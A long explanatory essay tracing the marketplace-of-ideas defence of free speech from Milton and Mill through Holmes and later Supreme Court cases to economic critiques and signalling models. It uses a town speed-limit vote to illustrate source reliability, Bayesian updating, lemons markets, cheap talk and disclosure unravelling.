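# Can a marketplace of ideas work when audiences cannot trust the speakers? Free speech, source reliability and AI-generated persuasion

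## From Milton to the Supreme Court: the marketplace of ideas and its assumptions about speakers

The marketplace of ideas is the view that when speakers compete freely to be believed, the truth tends to emerge, or at least people's beliefs tend to improve. It is one of the best-known arguments for free speech, and American judges have relied on versions of it for about a century. The view grew out of disputes over censorship, so its classic defenders concentrated on what a government may forbid. They wrote much less about how listeners can tell which speakers to believe, a problem that has grown now that software can produce a fluent argument for almost any position on request.

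Suppose a town is about to vote on a lower speed limit, and a resident finds two unsigned leaflets on the doormat. One writer claims that road injuries fell in the neighbouring town because it lowered its limit. The other replies that injuries were falling everywhere and the limit made no difference. Both write well and sound certain, and the resident knows nothing about either.

Each leaflet contains testimony, a claim that a speaker asks others to believe on the speaker's word. A speaker's reliability is how closely their claims track the truth, and their credibility is how reliable listeners think they are. A careful but unknown statistician may be highly reliable and have no credibility, while a practised fraud may be highly credible until exposed. Trust is a readiness to rely on a speaker's competence and honesty without checking each claim.

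Either writer might mislead the resident by misreading the figures, by lying, or by printing only true figures chosen for effect, such as those for the worst year before the change and the best year after it. The resident can check whether the conclusion follows from the figures. They can also consider the speaker's standing (record, expertise, motives, and what the speaker stands to lose from a lie), but not when the leaflets are unsigned. Finally, they can check the figures independently by reading the county's accident records.

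### Milton and the licensers

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that an official licenser approve every book and pamphlet before it was printed. The poet John Milton, in *Areopagitica* (1644), asked Parliament to withdraw the order. In the pamphlet's famous line, he asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" Much of his surrounding argument was more practical. He said that twenty licensers could not read everything, that nobody fit for the job would want it, and that whoever took it would need to be infallible. He also compared truth to a body that deceivers had hacked to pieces and scattered, and argued that banning new writing would stop the search for the missing parts. He used the language of trade to complain of monopoly, objecting that the state should not stamp and license knowledge "like our broadcloth and our woolpacks".

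In a passage that bears directly on the two leaflets, Milton imagines a reader who opens a licensed book, knows nothing of the licenser, and asks "who shall warrant me his judgment?" The bookseller answers that the state will. The reader replies that the state can be as wrong about a licenser as the licenser can be about an author. A reader who relies on the licenser's approval must still decide whether to trust the state that chose him. The same problem arises with any credential whose issuer the reader cannot assess.

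Milton's typical author is conscientious: a man who writes to the world "summons up all his reason and deliberation", searches, and consults judicious friends before he prints. His typical reader belongs to a nation of "quick, ingenious and piercing spirit", though Milton was addressing a Parliament he hoped to persuade. For duller readers, he argued that a fool will be a fool even with the best book, so censorship does him no good and deprives the wise of material. That argument does not help the resident with the leaflets, who is no fool but lacks the facts.

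Milton also disliked belief on trust. He called someone who holds a true doctrine only because the pastor says so "a heretic in the truth", and he mocked the busy merchant who hands his whole religion over to a respected clergyman. But he also conceded that truth can at first look less plausible than many errors, and he cared who was speaking. He recalled that the theologian Arminius set out to refute an anonymous tract and was converted by it, which Milton considered a corruption. He praised an earlier order requiring printers to register the author's name, or at least their own, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for unregistered books that proved mischievous or libellous. He would not tolerate Roman Catholicism at all, so the free and open encounter he defended was between Protestants, with at least a printer answerable for each book.

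### Mill's four grounds

Two centuries later the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the fullest defence of free discussion, and summed it up in four grounds:

- A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever denies this claims to be infallible.
- A silenced opinion that is mistaken will very often contain part of the truth, and since the prevailing view is rarely the whole truth, only a collision between them can supply the rest.
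- Even where the prevailing view is the whole truth, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of its reasons, unless someone contests it in earnest.
- Without that contest the meaning of the doctrine itself fades, until people repeat the words and no longer act on them.

A silenced opinion may be true or partly true, which is a reason to expect discussion to correct beliefs. Mill's concerns about prejudice and fading meaning are about how people hold beliefs that are already correct. So a debate might achieve much of what Mill wanted without changing anyone's mind.

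Mill had less confidence in truth than Milton. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's only real advantage was that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a favorable time. He was also guarded about open debate. He granted that free discussion often hardens sects, because partisans reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it, and he thought the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander".

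Mill wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only somewhat better. If sensible opinions still predominate, he argued, it is because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. This process can work without a competent majority at any given moment, but it seems to need time and enough listeners who notice when someone has answered an argument.

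Mill thought a person's judgment deserves confidence when that person has listened to everything critics could say and learned from whatever was right in it. But he thought people actually rely on "the world", by which each of them means a party, a sect, a church or a social class, and accident decides which. The causes that make a man an Anglican in London, he argued, would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. In the terms above, people grant credibility by a process that has little to do with reliability.

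Mill wanted listeners to hear opposing arguments from people "who actually believe them" and do their utmost for them, because he thought a teacher's summary of the other side was too weak. A few lines later, he says that if an important truth has no opponents, we should invent them and give them the best case a devil's advocate could devise. But if an imaginary opponent will do, the speaker's sincerity cannot be essential, and Mill perhaps valued sincere opponents mostly for their effort.

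Mill knew that speakers mislead by selecting facts as well as by stating falsehoods. He counted sophistry, the suppression of facts and the misrepresentation of an opponent's view among the gravest offences in controversy. But because people constantly commit these offences "in perfect good faith", he thought the law had no business punishing them. He left the matter to public opinion, which should honour anyone who states the other side fairly and keeps nothing back. That remedy works on speakers who have a reputation to lose, but it doesn't deter someone who distributes unsigned leaflets.

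Mill discusses trust in an aside on the courts. English law at the time refused evidence from anyone who would not profess belief in God and an afterlife, on the theory that such a person's oath was worthless. As Mill pointed out, the rule accepted every atheist who was willing to lie and rejected only those honest enough to admit an unpopular belief, which made it worse than having no test of honesty.

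### From "free trade in ideas" to the marketplace

The market metaphor entered the argument for free speech in 1919, in Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States*. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and others for wartime leaflets that attacked American intervention in Russia and called for a general strike. Schmidtz (2021), in *Freedom of Thought*, credits Holmes with the first explicit statement of the marketplace of ideas, though Holmes's own words were "free trade in ideas". The best test of truth, Holmes wrote, is the power of a thought to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He reasoned that time has overturned many beliefs people once fought for, and that everyone has to act on imperfect knowledge. He therefore called the Constitution an experiment and would permit suppression only against an imminent threat.

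This is a smaller claim than Milton's. The legal commentary *Marketplace of Ideas* observes that Holmes held that no better test of truth exists than competition, not that truth always or even usually emerges from it. But acceptance is only as good a test as the listeners' reasons for accepting, and Holmes did not say what those reasons had to be. One of the leaflet writers could win the town's vote by having the better prose style. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States* recounts that Holmes dismissed the publication as a "silly" leaflet by an "unknown man", and so no immediate danger. The speaker's obscurity became part of the argument for leaving him alone, which makes sense only if audiences tend to ignore people they have never heard of.

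The phrase "marketplace of ideas" entered the Court's opinions in 1953, in a dispute over hidden backers. Edward Rumely ran the Committee for Constitutional Government, a lobbying group that spent about $2 million between 1946 and 1950, largely on books and pamphlets. The law required lobbyists to disclose contributions of $500 or more. The group accepted sums above $490 only if the giver earmarked them for its publications, and it then recorded the money as sales. One buyer had it send a book against compulsory medical insurance to 15,550 libraries. When a committee of the House of Representatives demanded the buyers' names, Rumely refused, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court sided with him in *United States v. Rumely* on the narrow ground that the House had never authorised the inquiry. Justice William O. Douglas also addressed the constitutional question. He wrote that Rumely,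 like any other publisher, "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas", and he warned that people would grow afraid to read if officials could demand the names of a publisher's customers.

Douglas made a strong point about fear by treating the people who paid as readers. The House committee saw them as financiers of a campaign, most of whose recipients did not know who was behind it. Many were arguably both readers and financiers. Douglas, who brought the phrase "marketplace of ideas" into the Court's opinions, thus used it to protect a speaker who was withholding the information a listener might want in order to judge the speaker's motives.

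Twelve years later, Justice William Brennan gave the phrase its modern spelling and shifted attention to the audience, in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The statute at issue required the Post Office to hold back unsealed "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Post Office sent the addressee a card and treated no reply within twenty days as a refusal. The Court struck the statute down. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the justices rested the decision on the addressee's rights to avoid deciding whether foreign governments have any. Brennan wrote that a marketplace with sellers and no buyers would be "a barren marketplace of ideas". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes *Lamont* as the first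 case to protect listeners independently of any right of the speaker. So a listener may receive material from a source that the government considers thoroughly dishonest. The Court did not have to decide how the listener should treat that material. The justices have since used the phrase in cases on subjects as different as internet censorship and disparaging trademarks.

The philosopher Allan Hazlett notes in *Intellectual Trust and the Marketplace of Ideas* that Mill never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas", though it is now associated with him. The metaphor also fits his views only loosely. Mill thought that the minority side of a great practical question deserves encouragement as well as toleration, and an article on Mises Wire compares this to a subsidy, which has no place in a free market. Much later, economists and philosophers examined whether competition among ideas favours truth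 at all.

### How much a speaker's word is worth

Hazlett thinks that a marketplace of ideas works better when its participants trust one another to be open-minded, fair, honest and impartial. In his example, a political journalist has little reason to research and check a commentary if the audience will dismiss it unread. Listeners also have little reason to engage with someone they think is insincere, and he sees no prospect of a serious exchange with an anonymous stranger. Hazlett does not say that a marketplace without trust must fail, and he explicitly denies that anyone ought to trust the untrustworthy.

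Bayes's rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, makes it possible to say how much a distrusted speaker's word is worth. In its odds form the rule is:

*odds after hearing the speaker = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. The actual ratio measures the speaker's reliability, while the ratio a listener uses reflects the speaker's credibility.

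Suppose the resident starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the lower limit reduced injuries. A careful writer would claim a reduction in 80% of cases where there was one and 20% of cases where there was not. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the careful writer's claim moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A paid campaigner would claim a reduction in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the campaigner's unsupported claim leaves the resident at 50%.

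The resident cannot tell whether the careful writer or the paid one wrote the leaflet. If the two seem equally likely, the chance of reading this claim is 90% if it is true (the average of 80 and 100) and 60% if it is false (the average of 20 and 100). The ratio of these chances drops to 1.5, the odds that the claim is true to 3 to 2, and its probability to 60%. Doubt about the speaker has removed most of the testimony's value, but not all of it. The resident then reads the other leaflet, whose writer is equally likely to be careful or paid by the other side. By the same arithmetic, its ratio is 60/90, which returns the odds to 1 to 1.

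Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only when the sources are independent, meaning that the speakers' errors and motives do not share a common cause. Ten leaflets from one campaign office count roughly as one. Suppose the resident looks up the accident records, and such records support the correct answer nine times in ten, whichever answer that is. If they support the lower limit, the ratio is 90/10 and the probability rises from 50% to 90%. The resident needs some confidence in whoever kept the records, but no opinion about either writer.

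## Economists and philosophers test the claim that competition favours truth, from 1974

Holmes took the word "market" from economics but not the theory behind it. Half a century later, in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the University of Chicago economist Ronald Coase (1974) asked what that theory would imply. He noticed that educated people in the West judged the two markets by opposite assumptions. They thought that buyers of food or cars choose badly, that sellers cheat, and that governments are able and honest enough to step in. But when it came to books and newspapers, they thought that readers choose with fine discrimination, publishers serve the public, and a government that interfered would be clumsy and ill-motivated. A government might even suppress an opinion in an advertisement when it could not suppress the same opinion in a book.

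Coase saw no fundamental difference between the market for goods and the market for ideas. In both, producers have some reasons to be honest and some to lie, consumers know only part of what they need to know, and regulators usually mean well but are often incompetent or open to lobbying. He wanted the same tests applied to soap and books, though not the same laws. He thought the tests economists normally use made a much stronger case for intervention in ideas than in goods. He doubted that the public judges economic policies better than it judges food. Newspapers and political speeches contained many false statements, yet people would reject without consideration a "Federal Press Commission" modelled on the agency that polices advertising. Someone who spreads a harmful idea also does not compensate the people it harms.

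Coase attributed the double standard to intellectuals' self-interest and self-esteem, since ideas are their own trade. As evidence, he noted that newspapers had hardly objected to forty-five years of federal control over American broadcasting, and that British newspapers had supported the BBC's monopoly while getting its news bulletins kept off the air before seven in the evening. He also mocked journalists for defending the public's right to know by refusing to name their sources. A reader who does not know where a story came from, he pointed out, can hardly tell how much to believe it, and the resident with two unsigned leaflets has the same difficulty. Coase granted, though, that some sources would not speak frankly if they were named.

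Coase admitted that an interested party can still be right, and he did not recommend a policy. He argued that governments should regulate goods less if they are as inept as people assume when the subject is speech, and regulate ideas more if they are as capable as people assume when the subject is goods. But he declined to discuss the link between free speech and democracy, where the two markets seem to differ most. A ministry that controls criticism can hide its own mistakes, which a ministry that only regulates goods such as soap cannot do in the same way. Mill had this in mind when he argued that people are justified in acting on an opinion only if others are completely free to contradict it.

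### Whose ideas win

In *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984), the law professor Stanley Ingber argued that the doctrine is popular because it leads people to believe that they govern themselves. He called it a "legitimizing myth" because, in his view, the ideas that win are mostly those that suit established interests. He argued that the doctrine assumes people can discover and substantiate truth whatever their class or upbringing, and that listeners can separate the substance of an idea from its presentation. He thought both assumptions implausible in a society where a few companies own the means of mass communication and where schooling and custom shape what sounds reasonable.

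Ingber took some of his evidence from the law. Under Holmes's "clear and present danger" test, the government may punish speech that is about to cause serious harm. Ingber objected that this protects speakers only while they have little effect. In the late 1970s American Nazis wanted to march through Skokie, Illinois, which had a large Jewish community, and many commentators said the village should have let them because hardly anyone would have noticed. Ingber inferred that officials tolerate such speech because they expect it to fail, and he suspected they would have banned a march that looked likely to win converts. He was guessing about a hypothetical march, but the guess fits Holmes's contempt for the "silly" leaflet in *Abrams* fairly well.

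Ingber thought unequal money and skill could produce the bias without anyone planning it, and that beliefs change mainly when circumstances do. He wrote that the Depression abruptly taught Americans that poverty was not necessarily the fault of the poor. He rejected most proposals to repair the market by regulation because he feared they would preserve the bias or decay into censorship, and he asked courts to protect people's freedom to live differently as well as to speak. One problem with his theory is that it is hard to refute, because when an idea from outsiders succeeds, he can usually say that society absorbed it slowly into the status quo.

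A more modest version of his argument holds up better. If money and presentation largely decide which ideas people accept, false ideas with those advantages will spread about as often as true ones, and an idea's popularity will be weak evidence of its truth, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Freedom from the Marketplace of Speech* adds that the state creates private power over speech by enforcing property rights and contracts. On that view, a free market in speech leaves people subject to a different set of powerful actors.

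### The market-for-speech thesis

None of this tested the claim that competition favours truth, because nobody had stated it exactly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox gave it an exact form in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996). Their market-for-speech thesis holds that people will have more true beliefs in total if market forces alone regulate speech than if the government regulates it, or if private bodies do so by non-market means, as when a scientific journal refuses to print a paper. They define a true belief as one that fits the facts. If "true" meant "whatever survives open debate", the market would win by definition. They also allow true beliefs to count for more when the subject interests the believer.

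The thesis is false if even one restriction would leave people with more true beliefs than an unrestricted market does. Goldman and Cox consider several possible restrictions, such as a ban on false advertising. A defender of the thesis can reply that competitors will expose a lie, but they do so only when doing so is profitable, and perhaps none of them will if the whole industry tells the same lie.

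Goldman and Cox cite a study of physics journals which found that correction notices did little to stop a published mistake from spreading. That is some reason for journals to check papers before they appear, rather than print everything, leave readers to sort it out and correct errors afterwards.

Courts go further, because a judge may exclude a true statement to help jurors reach a true conclusion. Under the American federal rules of evidence, one purpose of which is to find the truth, a judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. It is hard to establish whether this works. Goldman and Cox concede that most of their examples are open to debate, but their argument from economic theory is stronger.

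### What a perfect market would maximise

Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include many buyers and sellers, free entry and full information. People count as better off when they get more of what they prefer, so the proof has no bearing on truth unless they want truth.

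Suppose that 30 people in the town will pay for an accurate report on the speed limit, and 70 will pay the same for a column telling drivers that they have been right all along. A perfectly competitive press would sell 30 reports and 70 columns, and by the economist's standard would have done its job. Sparrow and Goodin (2001), in *The Competition of Ideas*, draw the same conclusion from Goldman's later work. They argue that even an ideal market would pick out the truth only among people who seek nothing else. If people also want comfort, the market will supply some mixture of the two. Coase had similarly suspected that the public enjoys the struggle between truth and falsehood more than truth itself, so that writers can make a living only as long as the struggle continues.

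People probably want the truth in most matters that are important to them, but they can reward it only if they recognise it. Goldman and Cox note that people who pay for information agree to the price before they know what they will be told, and may be unable to judge whether it is true even afterwards. Sparrow and Goodin add that a market in ideas cannot meet the condition that buyers be fully informed, because a buyer who knew everything would have no need to buy ideas. In the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, low-quality sellers may drive out the rest when buyers cannot recognise quality. *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech* suggests that bad speech may drive out good in the same way.

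### Why one voter has little reason to check

Information is also what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep from people who have not paid. A newspaper can charge for a copy that reports the county's accident figures, but it can't charge when a reader tells someone else the figures. Since the newspaper collects only part of the benefit, it will tend to do less checking than its readers would together be willing to pay for.

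False beliefs raise the opposite problem. Someone who buys a bad car bears the loss, but when someone votes on a false belief, everyone shares the harm, and neither the voter nor whoever spread the falsehood compensates the others. Economists call this harm to others an external cost, and they expect people to be careless about it.

The speed-limit vote shows how large the gap can be. All the figures are assumptions. The right decision is worth £50 to each of the town's 20,000 residents, or £1 million altogether. One resident's vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Looking up the accident records takes an evening that the resident values at £20 and raises their chance of voting the right way from 50% to 90%.

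| | Calculation | Expected benefit of checking |
|---|---|---|
| To the resident | 0.4 × £50 ÷ 10,000 | £0.002 |
| To the whole town | 0.4 × £1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 | £40 |

The evening costs a resident £20 and is worth £40 to the town, but only a fifth of a penny of that goes to the resident, so self-interested residents stay at home. Even a resident who very much wants to know the truth has almost no material reason to find it out. If one resident did check and told everyone, the town would benefit even more, but that resident's share would still be tiny, and each neighbour would have a reason to wait for somebody else to do it first.

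The calculation assumes that people care only about themselves. A resident who valued each neighbour's gain at more than half of their own would find the trip worthwhile, and many people check things out of curiosity or duty. But the checking then depends on public spirit, which a theory that relies on market forces alone cannot take for granted.

### What a trial adds to competition

Goldman and Cox end by comparing the market with the adversarial trial, where speakers also compete. Each side gets a hearing whether or not an audience will pay for it. Each can question the other's witnesses, who risk punishment for lying under oath, and the jurors must hear both cases. The town could copy some of this by holding a public meeting where both leaflet writers answer questions and the accident records are available.

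Goldman and Cox acknowledge that trials have defects too, since richer parties can hire better lawyers and a court may fail to uncover crucial evidence. It is also hard to measure how well trials produce true beliefs. A factually wrong verdict need not come from a false belief, because jurors sometimes vote to send a message and the standard of proof requires them to acquit a defendant they think is only probably guilty. The comparison still shows that "competition" covers very different arrangements. A rule that guarantees a reply and an attentive audience may matter more than the number of speakers.

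### Ideas have no price

Sparrow and Goodin question whether a market in ideas exists at all. A market needs goods that someone owns and can hand over. Nobody owns an idea as such, and a person who passes one on still has it. It is also unclear what listeners give in exchange. It might be strength of belief, but one listener's strong belief does not leave less of the idea for others, and it does not obviously reward whoever thought of it.

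The missing price matters because economic arguments for markets depend mainly on prices. Herzog (2023), in *Citizen Knowledge*, traces those arguments to Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. If frost ruins a coffee crop, the price rises and people across the world use less coffee without hearing about the frost. The resident has no comparable figure that changes when a leaflet's central claim becomes doubtful. A count of believers is a poor substitute, since some of them may have copied their neighbours.

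Sparrow and Goodin consider two other versions of the metaphor. In the first, an idea resembles a telephone network, which becomes more useful as more people join. People who share ideas find it easier to deal with one another, but the largest network tends to absorb the rest, and its ideas need not be the truest. In the second, speakers are the buyers and compete for believers. This fits politics better, but speakers who compete this way have a motive to smear opponents or offer favours whenever those methods win more followers than accuracy does.

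Listeners also lack the feedback that ordinary buyers get. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Polluting Words* points out that anyone can tell when a television is broken, but a bogus idea is harder to detect. After the speed-limit vote, even a diligent resident will see only what happens under the limit the town chose, not what would have happened under the other. So a voter who trusted the wrong leaflet may trust the same writer next time.

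Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, criticises the marketplace metaphor by arguing that real markets do not produce truth either. American mail fraud and securities law regulates business statements more strictly than others, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at finding the truth. Joo complains that the Supreme Court nevertheless relied on the metaphor in *Citizens United* (2010) when it struck down limits on corporate political spending.

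These objections weaken the market metaphor more than the older argument for open debate. Milton and Mill never claimed that ideas have prices, and criticism can expose an error without anything resembling a sale. But the objections do rule out applying the economist's proof that markets are efficient to speech. Sparrow and Goodin prefer the metaphor of a garden, where a good idea may die in poor soil and a gardener sometimes has to pull up weeds. They admit that this leaves open who the gardener should be, a question Milton raised about the licenser.

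### The defenders' replies

One reply is to limit the claim to fields where mistakes tend to be discovered. In engineering, a false belief about how much weight a beam can carry may bring down a building, and in experimental science, other laboratories can repeat a measurement. Competing ideas in these fields do seem to improve over decades. The objection about missing feedback has little force there, and the theoretical arguments do not show otherwise.

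However, science is a poor example of a free market. Journals reject papers and universities decide whom to hire, and the market-for-speech thesis ranks this kind of private regulation below the market. Weissberg (1996), in *The Real Marketplace of Ideas*, calls the parallel between public debate and scientific research misinformed. Academic fields also differ in how often true ideas win. The economists Callais and Salter say that many true ideas in their own discipline lost to falsehoods because the falsehoods were convenient or suited people's biases.

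Defenders can also argue that truth needs more time to prevail, as Mill did when he relied on truth being rediscovered repeatedly. Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, lists false beliefs that many Americans hold despite some of the strongest speech protections in the world, among them that President Obama was born in Kenya. A false belief that lasts a few years does not refute a claim about centuries, but astrology, also on the list, has lasted about two thousand years. Even if truth prevails eventually, that is little help to a town that votes next month.

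The strongest reply to the economists is that a market's failure does not show that a regulator would do better. Truth on the Market's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023) argues that for misinformation on social media, government failure is worse than market failure. The market should be compared with the censors a country would actually get, who may be partisan or mistaken. Goldman and Cox accept both dangers but add that these do not show that regulation never helps. The reply seems sufficient as an argument against giving officials a general power to ban false statements.

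It does not answer other criticisms. The proof that competition satisfies preferences still does not show that competition favours truth, and the resident still has almost no material reason to check a claim. The failure of censors also does not show that journals and courts do worse than an open market, as the market-for-speech thesis requires. The public-good argument does not support censorship, because the usual remedy for a shortage is more supply, and a county can publish its accident records without silencing anyone. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, whose work Goldman and Cox discuss, went further and used the argument to defend free speech. He argued that because information benefits people who never pay for it, politicians as well as markets will undervalue it, so it needs strong constitutional protection.

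Some advocates of free speech have given up the stronger claim that truth will inevitably win. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, quotes a civil liberties lawyer named Sykes, who counts the marketplace metaphor among the arguments that have "outlasted their utility" because truth may not win. Holmes's weaker claim, that no better test exists, is harder to refute, but whether it holds depends on the question. For example, good accident records are a better test of whether a lower speed limit reduced injuries than the number of residents each leaflet persuades.

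## What can be learned from speakers who want to mislead? Formal results since 1970

Accident records are a better guide than a leaflet, but often the resident can't get them and has only what the two leaflet writers decide to print. The resident then has to assume that both writers would rather win than inform. Since 1970 economists have worked out how much a listener can learn in that position. In some of their models the listener learns nothing, while in others the listener learns the whole truth even though the speakers are completely selfish.

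### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) studied used cars because their owners know their faults and buyers do not. Suppose each car is worth between £0 and £100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, since a buyer always values it more than its owner does.

At a price of £60, only owners whose cars are worth less than £60 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth £30 to its owner and £45 to a buyer, so no buyer who understands the situation will pay £60. If the price drops to £45, owners who value their cars above £45 withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only £33.75 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of 0.75*p* to buyers, so no cars are sold at any price above zero. On average, each unsold car would have been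 worth £25 more to a buyer than to its owner.

Buyers' ignorance causes this only when sellers know more and act on it. If sellers knew as little as buyers, they would value an unknown car at £50 and buyers would value it at £75, so any price in between would suit both.

For leaflets, the reader's attention takes the place of money. Suppose a careful leaflet deserves ten minutes of a resident's time and a careless one deserves none. A hundred careless writers will publish whatever happens. A hundred careful writers will each do the research only if they expect residents to spend some minimum time reading the result, and these minimums are spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. If all 200 publish, half the leaflets are careful, so a resident who cannot tell them apart gives each one five minutes. The fifty careful writers who need more than that give up. Now only a third of the leaflets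 are careful, so each gets three minutes and twenty seconds, and more careful writers give up. This continues until no careful writers are left.

The figures are invented, and a real collapse would rarely be complete, because some people write carefully out of duty or for pay. In Akerlof's example the market for used cars vanishes, but here the careless leaflets keep arriving because they cost almost nothing to write.

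Akerlof concluded that a cheat harms both the people cheated and the honest businesses that close because customers can no longer recognise them as honest. Similarly, a false leaflet that nobody believes still does harm if it makes residents stop reading leaflets. Hazlett's political journalist is like these honest businesses, and has little reason to check a commentary that readers will dismiss.

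Akerlof also listed institutions that keep markets working. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere, and licences and diplomas certify skill. Because moneylenders in Indian villages knew their borrowers personally, they could lend to people whom city banks would refuse. Newspapers, professional bodies and personal acquaintance serve the same purpose for speech, but an unsigned leaflet has no such backing. Akerlof warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, which is roughly what Milton said about licensers.

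### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk means claims that speakers can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that cheap talk can convey some information even when the speaker and listener have different interests.

Suppose a traffic engineer knows which speed limit between 20 and 30 miles an hour would suit the town best. To the residents, every value in the range is equally likely. The engineer enjoys driving and always wants a limit one mile an hour higher than the residents would want if they had the facts. The residents know about this bias and will choose the limit after hearing from the engineer.

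An exact figure from the engineer is useless to the residents. If they believed it, the engineer would say 25 whenever the truth was 24. If they subtracted one to compensate, the engineer would add another. But the engineer can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose everyone understands "low" to mean between 20 and 23, and "high" to mean between 23 and 30. The residents then pick the middle of the range, 21.5 or 26.5. When the best limit is 23, the engineer wants 24, which is 2.5 away from both responses, so either word is equally good for the engineer. The engineer does better by saying "low" when the best limit is below 23 and "high" when it is above. The engineer therefore has no reason to lie, so the residents can believe what they hear.

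The dividing line has to be in the right place. If it were at 25, the residents would respond with a limit of 22.5 or 27.5. An engineer who knew that the best limit was 24.5 would want 25.5, which is closer to 27.5 than to 22.5, and would say "high" when the truth was "low".

In general, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the speaker's bias is *b*. With two messages and a cut at *a*, the listener responds with *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. A speaker at the cut wants *a* + *b*, and is indifferent between the two messages only if *a* + *b* is halfway between the two responses, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*. In the example *b* is 0.1, so the cut is at 0.3, or 23 miles an hour.

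With more messages, the same reasoning makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting limit step by step. If there are *N* intervals, the extra lengths add up to 4*b* × (1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 with some room left for the shortest interval, so *N* messages are possible only if

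2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which meets the condition, and three give 1.2, which does not. The table shows other cases. Its last column is based on the average squared gap between the limit the residents choose and the one that would be best for them.

| Engineer's bias | *b* | Most messages possible | Reduction in residents' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mph | 0.02 | 5 | 92% |
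| 0.5 mph | 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 1 mph | 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 2.5 mph or more | 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

A speaker with a modest bias can therefore be quite useful, even though nobody can check what the speaker says. The word "low", which goes against the engineer's known preference, is also more precise than "high", because it covers a range of three miles an hour rather than seven.

Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that a speaker who does not yet know the facts would prefer the most informative arrangement too. Being unable to speak more exactly leaves the engineer worse off. An engineer who could prove that the best limit was 24 might get 24, instead of the 26.5 that follows from "high".

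Communication can fail even when the speaker's bias is small. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone), where the speaker babbles at random and the listener ignores everything. If the residents ignore the engineer, the engineer has no reason to choose words carefully, and if the engineer chooses words at random, the residents are right to ignore the message. The words have no built-in meaning, and Dean notes that the speaker could use the names of football teams as messages. The two sides therefore need a shared understanding of what the words mean, which a newcomer or an anonymous writer may not have with the audience.

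Unlike the engineer, the leaflet writers have no range in which their interests match the resident's, because each wants to win the vote whatever the facts are. Their word therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like that of the paid campaigner in the Bayesian example. They can move a rational resident only with something the resident can check.

### Facts that a speaker can hide but not fake

Many speakers have evidence that can be checked, such as a laboratory certificate or audited accounts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of theory to 1981, when the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom assumed that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

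Suppose the county has tested the lower limit on a few streets and scored it from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It gave the certified result to the campaign for the lower limit, which can publish or withhold it but cannot alter it. The residents know that the campaign has the result. If they took silence to mean an average score of 50, a campaign with any score above 50 would publish. Only campaigns with scores below 50 would then stay silent, so the residents should take silence to mean an average of 25. But then every campaign with a score above 25 would publish, and the same reasoning repeats until only a campaign with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

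Economists call this unravelling. The residents don't need to trust the campaign, which cares only about winning. They learn the exact score by assuming the worst that is consistent with what the campaign has shown them.

Unravelling stops early if the campaign may have nothing to publish, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there is an even chance that the county never finished its test. Residents cannot tell whether a silent campaign is hiding a bad score or has no score to show, so their best estimate after silence is about 41. A campaign with a score of 30 does better by keeping quiet, because the residents will credit it with 41. This happens even if the residents reason perfectly. They can infer more from silence when everyone knows that the speaker has the facts, which is one argument for announcing tests publicly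 before anyone knows the results.

Real listeners also seem to be too trusting when a speaker says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the first earned more the higher the guess. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1. In the experiment, the informed players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when shown nothing, unless they had repeated feedback on their mistakes. The informed players' expectations about the guesses were accurate on average, and they withheld low numbers because doing so earned them more.

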